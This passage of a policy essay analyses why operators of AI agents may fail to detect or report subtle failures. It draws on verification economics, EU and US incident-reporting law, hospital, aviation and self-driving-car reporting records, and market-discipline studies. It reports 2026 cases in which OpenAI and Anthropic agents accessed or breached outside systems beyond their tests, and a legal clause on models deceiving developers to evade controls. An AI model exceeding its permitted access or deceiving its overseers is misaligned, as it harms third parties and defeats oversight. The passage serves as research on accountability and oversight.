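Even an operator that wants to look for failures has to consider the cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is reducing the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it. As the gap grows, a firm may find it profitable to use agents whose work nobody checks and leave part of the risk to others.

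Their model ranks tasks by a number *i* from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. In its simplest form, the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking it are

*c*ₐ = *i* / *K* and *c*ₕ = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here *K* stands for computing power and reusable knowledge, *w* for the wage of a human checker, *t* for the time it takes for a mistake to become apparent, and *S* for the checker's experience. Doubling *K* halves the cost of automation, *c*ₐ, but doesn't affect the cost of checking, *c*ₕ. A firm automates a task if *c*ₐ is below the human wage, and has somebody check the work if *c*ₕ is below *B*, the most it is willing to pay for verification. If automation is cheaper than the human wage but checking isn't below *B*, the firm uses the agent without checking its work.

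In a made-up example, a shop pays $4 for a human to handle a refund request, $1 for an agent to handle it, and $3 for a person to check the agent's work. Checking every refund would use up the entire saving. If the agent's cost falls to 10 cents, the shop saves $3.90 on each unchecked refund and 90 cents on each checked one. The shop can now afford to check every refund, but checking makes up nearly all of the remaining cost, so a competitor that skips it can charge far less.

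Checking can even become more expensive in the model. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if agents take over the routine tasks, fewer people gain the experience to check the agents' work. In an extension of the model, experts' pay may also rise faster than their speed. For example, if a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast, but pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, each check costs 41% more.

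The paper derives all of this from equations that its authors chose. It doesn't estimate the cost of checking in any industry or show how that cost has changed. Its evidence comes from other people's research, such as a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding fits the paper's account of lost experience, but it doesn't show that checking has become more expensive. The paper also cites cases such as Zillow, a property company whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses until it closed its home-buying business in 2021. Zillow's losses show that automated decisions can go wrong for some time before anyone stops them, but they don't show that checking those decisions would have cost too much.

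The most obvious objection is that AI can do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues include this in their model, where AI checks become almost free as computing power grows. They warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks, so cheap checks would create false confidence. To model this, they assume that AI checking makes agents drift much faster from what people want, but they don't measure how much faster. The tests of AI judges described earlier gave mixed results. Judges did poorly at spotting false successes, but rather well when they had the policy and a list of things to look for. For refunds, a simple program that compares two numbers would be enough, and it wouldn't share a language model's blind spots.

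Cheaper checks won't necessarily persuade an operator to look for failures. Undetected subtle failures cost the shop 2% × $20 = 40 cents per refund, so it would pay 1 cent per refund for a program that finds them. The operator's own *B* for the same program is minus 16 cents. Reducing the cost of checking to zero would solve the problem Catalini and colleagues describe, but the operator would still have no reason to look. They do note that stricter liability would raise *B*, though this is difficult for subtle failures because few of them come to light.

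### What looking took in one laboratory

Data & Society's fieldwork illustrates the work involved when people do want to find mistakes. It describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could carry out ordinary research tasks properly. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged the results across the group.

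The agent's numbers fell within the permitted margin, so the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. A check of the output alone would have passed the agent, but the same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

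The lead researcher, whom the fieldwork calls Ryo, described another error that is hard to see. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment of the fly's movement. Ryo uses his knowledge of how flies walk to check quickly whether an analysis makes sense. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. But this check wouldn't reveal a one-frame shift, because the lines would still alternate.

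Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Data & Society cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Reading a log of that length for each of 10,000 refunds a month would take about 5,000 hours.

Data & Society concludes that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see the relevant parts of its work, and have real control over it. It finds that companies more often supply a pause button or a request for approval, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. It recommends that organisations using agents give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the work, and that they arrange access to logs in advance so that they don't depend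 on the vendor's goodwill.

These observations come from one laboratory, so they can't show how often agents make such mistakes. The setting was also unusually favourable to finding them, because the scientists were there to look for mistakes and didn't have to refund a client when they found one. An operator would need the same kind of expertise and patience, and would have to pay for checks that could leave it owing refunds.

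### What European law requires

The law could require operators to look for failures instead of leaving the decision to them. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems used in recruitment, education and decisions about credit. The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it, while a deployer uses the system. An operator may be either or both.

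Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, so they must look for failures rather than wait for complaints. But the effort has to be proportionate to the risks, and providers write their own monitoring plans.

Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The last rule would prohibit an operator from deleting its logs every month. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

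Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other incidents, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. An operator that never notices a failure therefore doesn't miss the deadline, though it may have broken Article 72 by not monitoring properly.

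The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. All three articles concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect on AI agents before those dates.

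### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address much rarer events. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that builds a refund agent on somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues list as any of the following:

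- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training)
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Unusually, the deception clause covers an event before it has harmed anyone. New York's law originally had its own thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but legislators replaced them with California's definition.

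| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers must pass on what they identify | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the firm becomes aware | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |
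| Duty to look | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Large developers must publish how they identify critical incidents | Similar to California's |
| In force in December 2026 | Not in practice | Yes, since January 2026 | No |
| Covers the overpaid lamp | No | No | No |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the timetable as of early October 2026, California's reporting duty will be the only one of these with much practical effect in December.

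SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, so it would be unfair to criticise it for leaving out everyday failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded it, advises legislators to set reporting thresholds that fit a law's purpose. But regulators will learn almost nothing about how often ordinary agents fail from the reports that developers file under SB 53.

### Subtle failures that the law might reach

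Some subtle failures fall within the European rules. If a recruiting agent systematically rejects older applicants, for example, that could breach laws against discrimination and count as a serious incident. No applicant can see the pattern from her own rejection letter, but a provider that analyses its data as Article 72 requires might find it. The provider probably has nothing to report if the agent misreads dates and rejects one qualified applicant.

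Small losses spread across many people are harder to classify. Sidhu and colleagues list as open questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many people or deployments. The 40-cent rounding losses described earlier might look serious if counted as one incident and trivial if counted as 100,000. Sidhu and colleagues also note that some other dangerous industries routinely record near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. Data & Society would go further and have organisations report results that an agent reached by an unacceptable method, such as the fly that stood in for the group. None of the three laws requires a report just because the method was unacceptable.

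An outsider can check more easily whether an operator has met a duty to look for failures than a duty to report them. Suppose a contract or a law required the refund operator to have a person check 300 randomly chosen refunds a month. At $3 each, the checks would cost $900. If 2% of refunds had subtle failures, the sample would contain six on average, with about a 0.2% chance of containing none. Reporting those six would cost the operator another $48, after allowing for the penalties it would avoid. The operator would therefore do the checks if the expected fine for skipping them were more than about $950 a month. The fine could be far smaller than the penalties needed to make an operator report subtle failures on its own, because a regulator can ask for the 300 records.

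The records would show that somebody had checked the refunds, but not how well. An operator could check all 300 against the same outdated policy the agent used and truthfully report finding no mistakes.

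## What happened where operators had to report on themselves

Hospitals, airlines and carmakers were reporting their own failures long before AI agents existed. If the argument is right, they should have reported most of the failures that were easy to detect and few of those that were hard to detect. Checking this requires an independent count of the failures, and such counts are rare.

Even a second count leaves a problem. Outsiders hear of a failure from the operator only if the operator notices it and then passes it on, so

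share reported = share noticed × share of noticed failures passed on.

A regulator who learns of only 10% of failures can't tell whether the operator noticed only those and reported them all, or noticed every failure and hid the other 90%. To find out, someone also has to see the operator's internal records.

### Falls and fluid overloads in hospitals

The best data come from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must track the harm their care causes and analyse why it happened. Most rely heavily on incident reports from staff.

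*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), compared those reports with an independent count. Reviewers took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the medical records, then physicians examined the suspicious cases and found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their own systems contained each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

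The share captured varied a lot by type of event:

| Type of event | Events in the sample | Captured by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Early-stage or unstaged pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or confusion from medication | 29 | 7 |
| Excessive bleeding from medication | 15 | 2 |
| Food or fluid in the lungs | 11 | 1 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

There were only five falls, but if every type of event had the same 14% chance of being captured, all five would be recorded in only about one in 19,000 samples. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the nearly 50 types of event in which a pattern could have appeared by chance. The difference is roughly what we would expect from the argument, because a fall happens at one moment, often with a noise, and everyone knows it shouldn't have happened, while excess fluid builds up over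 hours in a patient who was already ill.

Severity made no significant difference to whether hospitals captured an event. They captured only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability, and the ones they missed included four deaths from bleeding after patients were given blood-thinning drugs.

HHS OIG also asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported the other events. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought that staff hadn't seen anything to report, for example because nobody had made an obvious error, the harm was a known side effect, or the symptoms appeared after the patient went home. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report. The administrators suspected that staff hadn't reported these because they were short of time or thought a colleague would.

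These answers suggest that staff did not report events because they could not see them, but the answers are second-hand. The administrators were explaining to a federal inspector, two years after the event, why other people had not reported, and they might not have volunteered that nurses feared blame. HHS OIG also warned that hospitals may have withheld some records because of liability, in which case the hospitals had captured more than 14% of events.

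The reports went to the hospital's own safety staff, not to patients or regulators. So the 14% mostly measures whether an organisation learns of its own failures, and is weak evidence of whether it would tell anyone else. Because administrators heard mainly about falls, they worried that they were spending too much on preventing them and too little on things like blood clots. A software company that learns of its refund agent's failures only through complaints would probably also spend too much on the failures people complain about and too little on the rest.

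The outside inspectors didn't correct this. Officials from the three organisations that accredited hospitals said their surveyors looked at how a hospital used its information, and wouldn't examine how it collected that information unless something else went wrong.

### What hospitals knew and didn't pass on

Some American states require hospitals to report certain serious events. Of the 293 events, 35 met a state's reporting rules. According to American Medical News (2012), hospitals had reported three of them. In one other case, a hospital had an internal record of a patient's excessive bleeding but didn't send it to the state. For the remaining 31, hospitals had no record that staff had recognised the event.

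Hospitals had therefore noticed 4 of the 35 events and reported 3 of those 4. HHS OIG concluded that hospitals mostly failed to identify events, and seldom neglected to report the ones they knew about. Four known events are weak evidence of how honest hospitals are, but concealment doesn't easily explain the other 31 unless staff deliberately left things out of the records.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Physicians and nurses found 299 harmful events, and in 2023 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 35% of the 266 (94 events) and missed 49%. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%.

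That is a big improvement on 14%, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because the newer one includes events caught by any surveillance system, not just incident reports. Hospitals had found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring (an event could count under both). Much of the gain may therefore come from systems that search for harm rather than from staff becoming more willing to report it.

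The reasons for missing events had hardly changed. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff didn't regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and couldn't separate another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Hospitals said their systems should have caught only 8%. HHS OIG blamed narrow definitions of harm, which differ between hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that several hospitals required disclosure only for events that led to serious injury or death. A narrow definition can be an honest mistake, but it also saves work and embarrassment, and it lets whoever writes it decide in advance which events the organisation won't have to report.

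In the companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), HHS OIG reviewers determined which of the 94 captured events hospitals had to report to a state or to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Hospitals had reported 5 of the 15 events that required it. States received one of the eight reports due to them. Two of the missing reports were for events that contributed to a patient's death.

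These hospitals knew of the event and had a legal reason to report it, so failure to notice can't explain why they didn't. HHS OIG thought confusion over the rules probably contributed. One hospital didn't report an intestinal infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission. That could be an honest disagreement, but not reporting could also benefit the hospital, because Medicare cuts payments to the hospitals with the worst scores for infections and similar conditions. HHS OIG had already warned in 2017 that hospitals might be departing from the federal definitions.

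Together, the two studies suggest that hospitals got much better at noticing harm, with no sign that they got better at reporting it to the authorities. Better detection alone may therefore not be enough. However, 15 events is a small sample, and HHS OIG counted "don't know" answers as not reported when it asked hospitals in 2023 about October 2018.

### When everyone can see the fall but not the missing report

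When care providers had to report falls to an outsider, they left out many serious ones. According to a September 2025 title on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page, nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls with major injury and hospitalisation. Agencies that care for people at home failed to report over half. It was simple to count these falls independently, because hospitals bill Medicare when they treat a resident for an injury such as a broken hip.

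Staff at the nursing home must have known about these falls, and the residents, their families and the hospitals knew too. But the reports feed into the quality scores that Medicare publishes, and a family comparing nursing homes cannot see that a fall is missing from a score. The discovery probability *q* therefore has to be the probability that an outsider who relies on the report discovers the failure. For families comparing homes, it was close to 0 until HHS OIG matched the bills to the reports, even though it was close to 1 for the resident's own family.

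This is the strongest evidence in the health data that incentives affected reporting, but it isn't conclusive, because a busy nurse can also forget to tick a box. It does show that a failure can be visible to the person it hurts and still be missing from the record everyone else relies on. Similarly, complaining to a shop about a wrongly refused refund doesn't inform its other customers.

RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects that HHS OIG's hospital counts include the side effects of standard treatment as harm, such as bleeding in a patient who needed a blood thinner to prevent a stroke. This is a fair point about the word "harm". HHS OIG judged only 43% of the 2018 events preventable, so a hospital that missed half of the harmful events didn't necessarily miss half of its mistakes. The objection is much weaker for the 15 events that hospitals had captured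 and were required to report.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such near misses, but few trusted an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, the reports have instead gone to the space agency NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names before sharing anything. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports voluntarily.

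Someone who files also gets limited immunity, a real version of the discount for confessing that Kaplow and Shavell modelled. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The immunity doesn't cover:

- accidents and criminal offences, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the names attached
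- deliberate violations
- cases that show a lack of qualification or competence
- pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years

Immunity, like any reduced penalty for confessing, matters little to someone who doesn't expect to be caught, so on its own it would mostly attract reports of visible mistakes. Pilots also report subtle ones, probably because a confidential report does them so little harm. In terms of the earlier rule, NASA gets *R* close to zero, and then even a small sense of duty is enough to make pilots report.

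An AI operator could report to a body like this without losing clients. In the invented example, lost business made up $5 of the $10 cost of a report, and confidentiality would remove that $5. But it would do this by keeping the shop from learning about the failure, so the shop would go on paying $80 for lamps.

NASA warns users of the database not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often things go wrong. People choose whether to report, and NASA doesn't verify most of what they write. A rise in reports about a runway could mean that it has become more dangerous, or just that a union newsletter reminded pilots about the immunity.

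Between 2001 and 2004, NASA sought an independent count of aviation incidents by telephoning about 24,000 airline pilots and asking how often they had experienced particular events. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the answers implied at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as other government monitoring systems showed. NASA had refused to release the data, partly because they could damage public confidence in the airlines and the airlines' commercial welfare, although it had no airline business of its own. The National Research Council reviewed the survey in 2009 and found enough problems with the questions that it advised against using the data to estimate rates. The share of aviation incidents that go unreported, and the reason they go unreported, therefore remain unknown.

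### The Cruise crash

American law gives makers of self-driving cars less choice about reporting. Since June 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required them and the firms that operate the cars to report crashes. The order also covers driver-assistance systems. In 2023, a firm had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it and send an update ten days later.

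On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash the next day but left out the dragging. It also showed journalists a video that ended before the car moved again. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In some of those meetings, staff played the full video without comment and hoped regulators would notice the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked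 for the full video, and received it on 13 October. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines, a small amount for a company of its size: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. The crash and the state of the business contributed heavily to these outcomes, so the losses should not all be counted as a penalty for silence.

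This case fits the prediction badly. The dragging was very easy to detect, with a victim, rescuers at the scene and a video recording, so an operator that weighed *q* × *S* against *R* should have reported it at once. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and didn't find that the evidence established an intent to deceive. But in the criminal case, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Investigators described the motive differently even though they had the emails, messages and video and knew exactly who had known what.

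With driver-assistance systems, by contrast, the manufacturer may not know that a crash happened. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla largely received crash data from its cars only when an airbag or a similar device deployed. Airbags deploy in about 18% of the crashes that American police record, so Tesla might never learn of many of the others, although it designed the system that collects the data. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many crash reports months late, which Tesla attributed to a fault in its data collection. Nobody has an independent count of the crashes covered by NHTSA's reporting order, so the share missing is unknown here too.

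### AI agents in 2026

No independent count exists for AI agents either, but several incidents in 2026 have dates that can be compared. In all of them, the operator's own agent caused the trouble. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that security reporting normally assumes a malicious attacker and an operator who is the victim. A company that reports that its own software got into someone else's systems can expect less sympathy than a victim would, because it is admitting to something it may have to pay for.

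| Event | Who noticed first | When the operator knew | When it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Australia's Medicare on 18 June | OpenAI, apparently | August | To the Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Full technical report on 26 August |
| Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations, from April onwards | Unclear | 30 July at the latest | 30 July |
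| Events at Google in May | Unclear | September at the latest | Confirmed in September |

Australia's prime minister revealed the case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government heard about the access exactly twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI learned of it after six to eleven weeks, and the government heard 10 to 40 days after that. A 15-day deadline that starts when the operator becomes aware, like the one in the European rules, would have been met only if OpenAI learned of the access on 26 August or later. Whether an operator meets such a deadline therefore depends heavily on a date that the operator itself supplies.

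Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, so it had good reason to expect trouble, but it still took a week after the attack ended to connect the attack with its test. The five weeks until the technical report shouldn't be counted as silence, because a proper investigation takes time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own account on the same day as the report.

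The incidents at Anthropic also happened during tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and went back to April, which puts the earliest breach three to four months before Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July. Anthropic knew by that date, but it could have found out that day or weeks earlier. Google's confirmation came at least three months after the events, and its date doesn't show when Google found out either.

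These cases were mostly tests or internal runs, and no client was paying for completed tasks. They show that operators can take weeks or months to detect and disclose what their agents did, but not that payment for completion causes the delay. They may even suggest that long delays happen without such payment. The companies had other reasons to stay silent, such as their reputations and possible lawsuits, and other reasons to delay, such as wanting to be sure before blaming a fault on their own system.

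The Medicare case counts somewhat against the argument. If the Australian government had noticed nothing, as the dates suggest, then OpenAI reported a failure that nobody else had found. A purely selfish operator would do that only if it thought discovery was likely. OpenAI might have thought so by September, because the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to its agents and employees who know about an incident can talk. The timing also fits the possibility that one discovery led companies to search their old records for more. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, and OpenAI learned in August about what had happened in June. The dates alone can't establish this, but a company that finds one failure would be expected to look for others.

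The delays in the table are probably shorter than the typical delay. An incident from May 2026 that takes a year to surface can't be on any list compiled in October 2026, and one that never surfaces won't be on a later list either.

### Telling concealment from ignorance

The hospital studies come closest to separating ignorance from incentives, because HHS OIG had both its own count and the hospitals' records. The hospitals had no record of most missed events. This could mean that ignorance explains most of the gap and that incentives matter little.

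But under premise 4, incentives can also cause ignorance. The hospital that defines harm narrowly and the carmaker that gets data only from crashes in which airbags deploy may have had good reasons, or may have found the result convenient, and the missing records look the same either way.

A more informative study would compare failures that are equally hard to notice but cost different people money. Suppose the operator of the refund agent finds 60% of the cases in which the agent failed to charge the operator's $1 fee, but only 5% of the cases in which it overpaid a shopper by $20. The operator can find either error by comparing two numbers in the logs. If it missed errors only because they were hard to notice, it would miss both kinds equally often, so the difference would have to come from where it chose to look. None of the studies above made such a comparison, and for AI agents only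 the operators have the data to make it.

The comparison also requires that the logs still exist. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six-month minimum for keeping logs under the European rules may run out before anyone recognises an attack that gradually compromised an agent. Six months would have been long enough for all four incidents in the table, but not for HHS OIG, which asked hospitals about events from five years earlier. In some cases, the hospitals said nobody knew whether a report had been made.

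## Whether reputation and competition make operators candid

Hospitals and carmakers report their failures mainly to regulators, but the operator of the refund agent also has a client that can take its business elsewhere. Many firms do careful work that no contract could enforce, simply to keep their customers. This is good reason to doubt Premise 5, the claim that neither the market nor the client supplies the missing detection.

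### What the operator could lose

Outsiders find about ten of the agent's 200 subtle failures each month, or 120 a year. If each discovery is independent, the chance that they find none in a given month is about 1 in 28,500. An operator that wants to keep the shop as a customer for years can't expect to hide everything, and the shop has other suppliers to choose from.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that the threat of losing customers makes a firm keep its promises if the future profit it would lose by breaking them, discounted to today's value, is larger than what it would gain. This requires a price well above cost, because a firm that only breaks even loses nothing when a customer leaves. A client may therefore have good reason to pay more than the lowest price.

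Suppose the shop's future business is worth $40,000 in profit to the operator. Reporting the subtle failures costs $2,000 a month, so the operator should report them if silence creates more than a 5% chance each month of losing the shop. In the original example, ten discoveries cost the operator $400, equivalent to only a 1% chance of losing the shop. But the shop would probably leave at once if it learned that the operator was hiding 200 mistakes a month, so 5% is a low threshold.

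Candour could be profitable if the shop could tell which operators are candid. The overpayments cost the shop 40 cents per request, and reporting them costs the operator 20 cents. If the reports let the shop recover its money, it could pay a candid operator $1.30 per request instead of $1, and both would be 10 cents better off.

### Ten errors in 10,000 refunds

Finding a failure doesn't show that anyone hid it. If the shop finds ten overpayments in 10,000 refunds, the error rate appears to be 0.1%, which suggests a very good agent. To infer that there were another 190, the shop would have to know that it finds only one overpayment in twenty. An agent that made only ten subtle mistakes, all of which the shop found, would leave the same record.

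If the shop's manager complains, the operator can apologise, refund ten fees and say it didn't know. That may well be true, and the ten discoveries don't disprove it. Proof that the operator hid failures has to come from inside its company, such as from internal messages or a former employee.

Without proof, the shop can still check, each time it finds an overpayment, whether the operator had already reported it. A fully candid operator would have reported all ten, while one that reported 50 of the 200 to look honest would have reported only two or three. After a year, the shop would have about 120 cases, enough to estimate roughly what share of failures the operator reports, if those cases are typical of the rest. The estimate works whether the operator hides failures or never looks for them.

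This is a real weakness in premise 5, but only if a shop keeps such a record and has a better supplier to switch to. If every operator stays silent about subtle failures, they all score zero, and the shop gains nothing by switching.

### When the threat of losing clients pays for checking

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, apply the theory of repeated dealing to firms that buy answers from AI developers and resell them. They call these firms "AI agents", but in the terms used here they are operators. Each one picks a model and a price, then privately decides how much effort *e* to put into checking. Checking costs *c*(*e*) and reduces the chance of a hallucination, such as a false claim to have performed an action, from *h*₀ to

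*h*(*e*) = *h*₀ × exp(−*β* × *e*),

where *β* measures how well checking works. A client who gets a hallucination notices it, leaves and never comes back. The operator therefore makes the effort only if

*c*(*e*) ≤ *δ* × [*h*₀ − *h*(*e*)] × *V*,

where *V* is the value of keeping the client and *δ* is the weight the operator gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. If *δ* is zero, it doesn't check at all. If it is patient enough, it checks, and it checks more when more of its clients have a lot to lose from mistakes, as in law or medicine.

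The result depends on clients noticing every hallucination. If they notice only a share *q* of them, the right-hand side becomes *δ* × *q* × [*h*₀ − *h*(*e*)] × *V*. *V* rises a little because clients stay longer, but not enough to make up for a small *q*.

In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, the cheaper model hallucinates 20% of the time, and one unit of checking effort halves that rate. The model and the checking together cost 0.175 per answer. To make the effort worthwhile for the operator, the price has to be 0.36 if clients notice every hallucination and 1.61 if they notice only 5% of them.

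A client who gains 3 from a correct answer and loses 10 from a hallucination, noticed or not, comes out 1.35 ahead per answer on average at a price of 0.36. At 1.61 she is only 0.10 ahead, less than the 0.35 she would gain from an unchecked service sold at cost. With *q* at 5%, the best contract for clients like her pays for just enough checking to reduce hallucinations from 20% to about 15%. The best contract for the example's other clients, who gain 1 and lose 1.5, pays for no checking.

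No one in this model reports failures, so it explains when operators check their work but not when they admit mistakes. It supports the earlier conclusion that operators have good reason to look for visible failures and little reason to look for subtle ones.

Leaving after a single failure can also backfire. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies clients who can quit at any time and can't tell whether poor results come from bad luck or from the provider quietly switching to a cheaper model. Suppose the contract pays only if every task succeeds, and the client leaves at the first failure. The provider then never gets paid, so it might as well use the cheapest model. The paper proposes payments that depend on how strongly the results so far suggest that the provider used the better model, designed to work whenever the client leaves. But those results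 have to come from some measure of quality, and a failure that the measure misses doesn't affect the payment.

### An experiment with 936 students

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested market discipline in the laboratory, with students as buyers and sellers. Four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could find out which. A treatment that solved only small problems cost the seller 2 points, and one that solved both kinds cost 6. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer.

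A seller could cheat by using the cheap treatment on a big problem (undertreatment) or by charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one (overcharging). Dulleck and colleagues ran the market with every combination of four conditions:

- liability: the seller has to solve the problem
- verifiability: the buyer sees which treatment the seller provided and pays the price for that one
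- reputation: buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before, but can't see how those sellers treated others
- competition: buyers can choose among the four sellers

The table shows how often sellers undertreated buyers with big problems and how efficient the market was, measured as the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
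|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability or verifiability: undertreatment | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| No liability or verifiability: efficiency | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability only: undertreatment | 60% | 38% | 53% | 36% |
| Verifiability only: efficiency | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability only: efficiency | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |

Without liability or verifiability, competition reduced the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4 points and brought in more buyers, but it didn't reduce undertreatment, and neither did reputation. Market discipline failed here even though undertreatment was fairly easy to notice. Buyers saw their earnings after each round and could work out that the seller hadn't solved their problem. They wouldn't have had that information if the failures had been subtle.

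The combination of reputation and competition worked better when buyers could also see which treatment they got. Undertreatment fell from 60% to 36%, and efficiency rose from 16% to 46%. Clients may similarly be able to make more use of an operator's reputation if they can see what an agent did, and not just that it closed the request.

More surprisingly, without liability or verifiability, reputation alone reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, even though buyers couldn't detect it. This may be because a buyer who pays the lower price knows that the seller didn't overcharge her, so honest sellers can stand out. An operator can stand out in the same way by reporting a failure nobody else would have found.

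Liability worked so well in the experiment because the design made undertreatment impossible, whereas a real client has to notice a failure before it can hold anyone liable. The sellers also got a free and perfect diagnosis, which operators don't. And sellers had no way to admit a past mistake, so the experiment measured how honestly they worked rather than how candid they were about failures.

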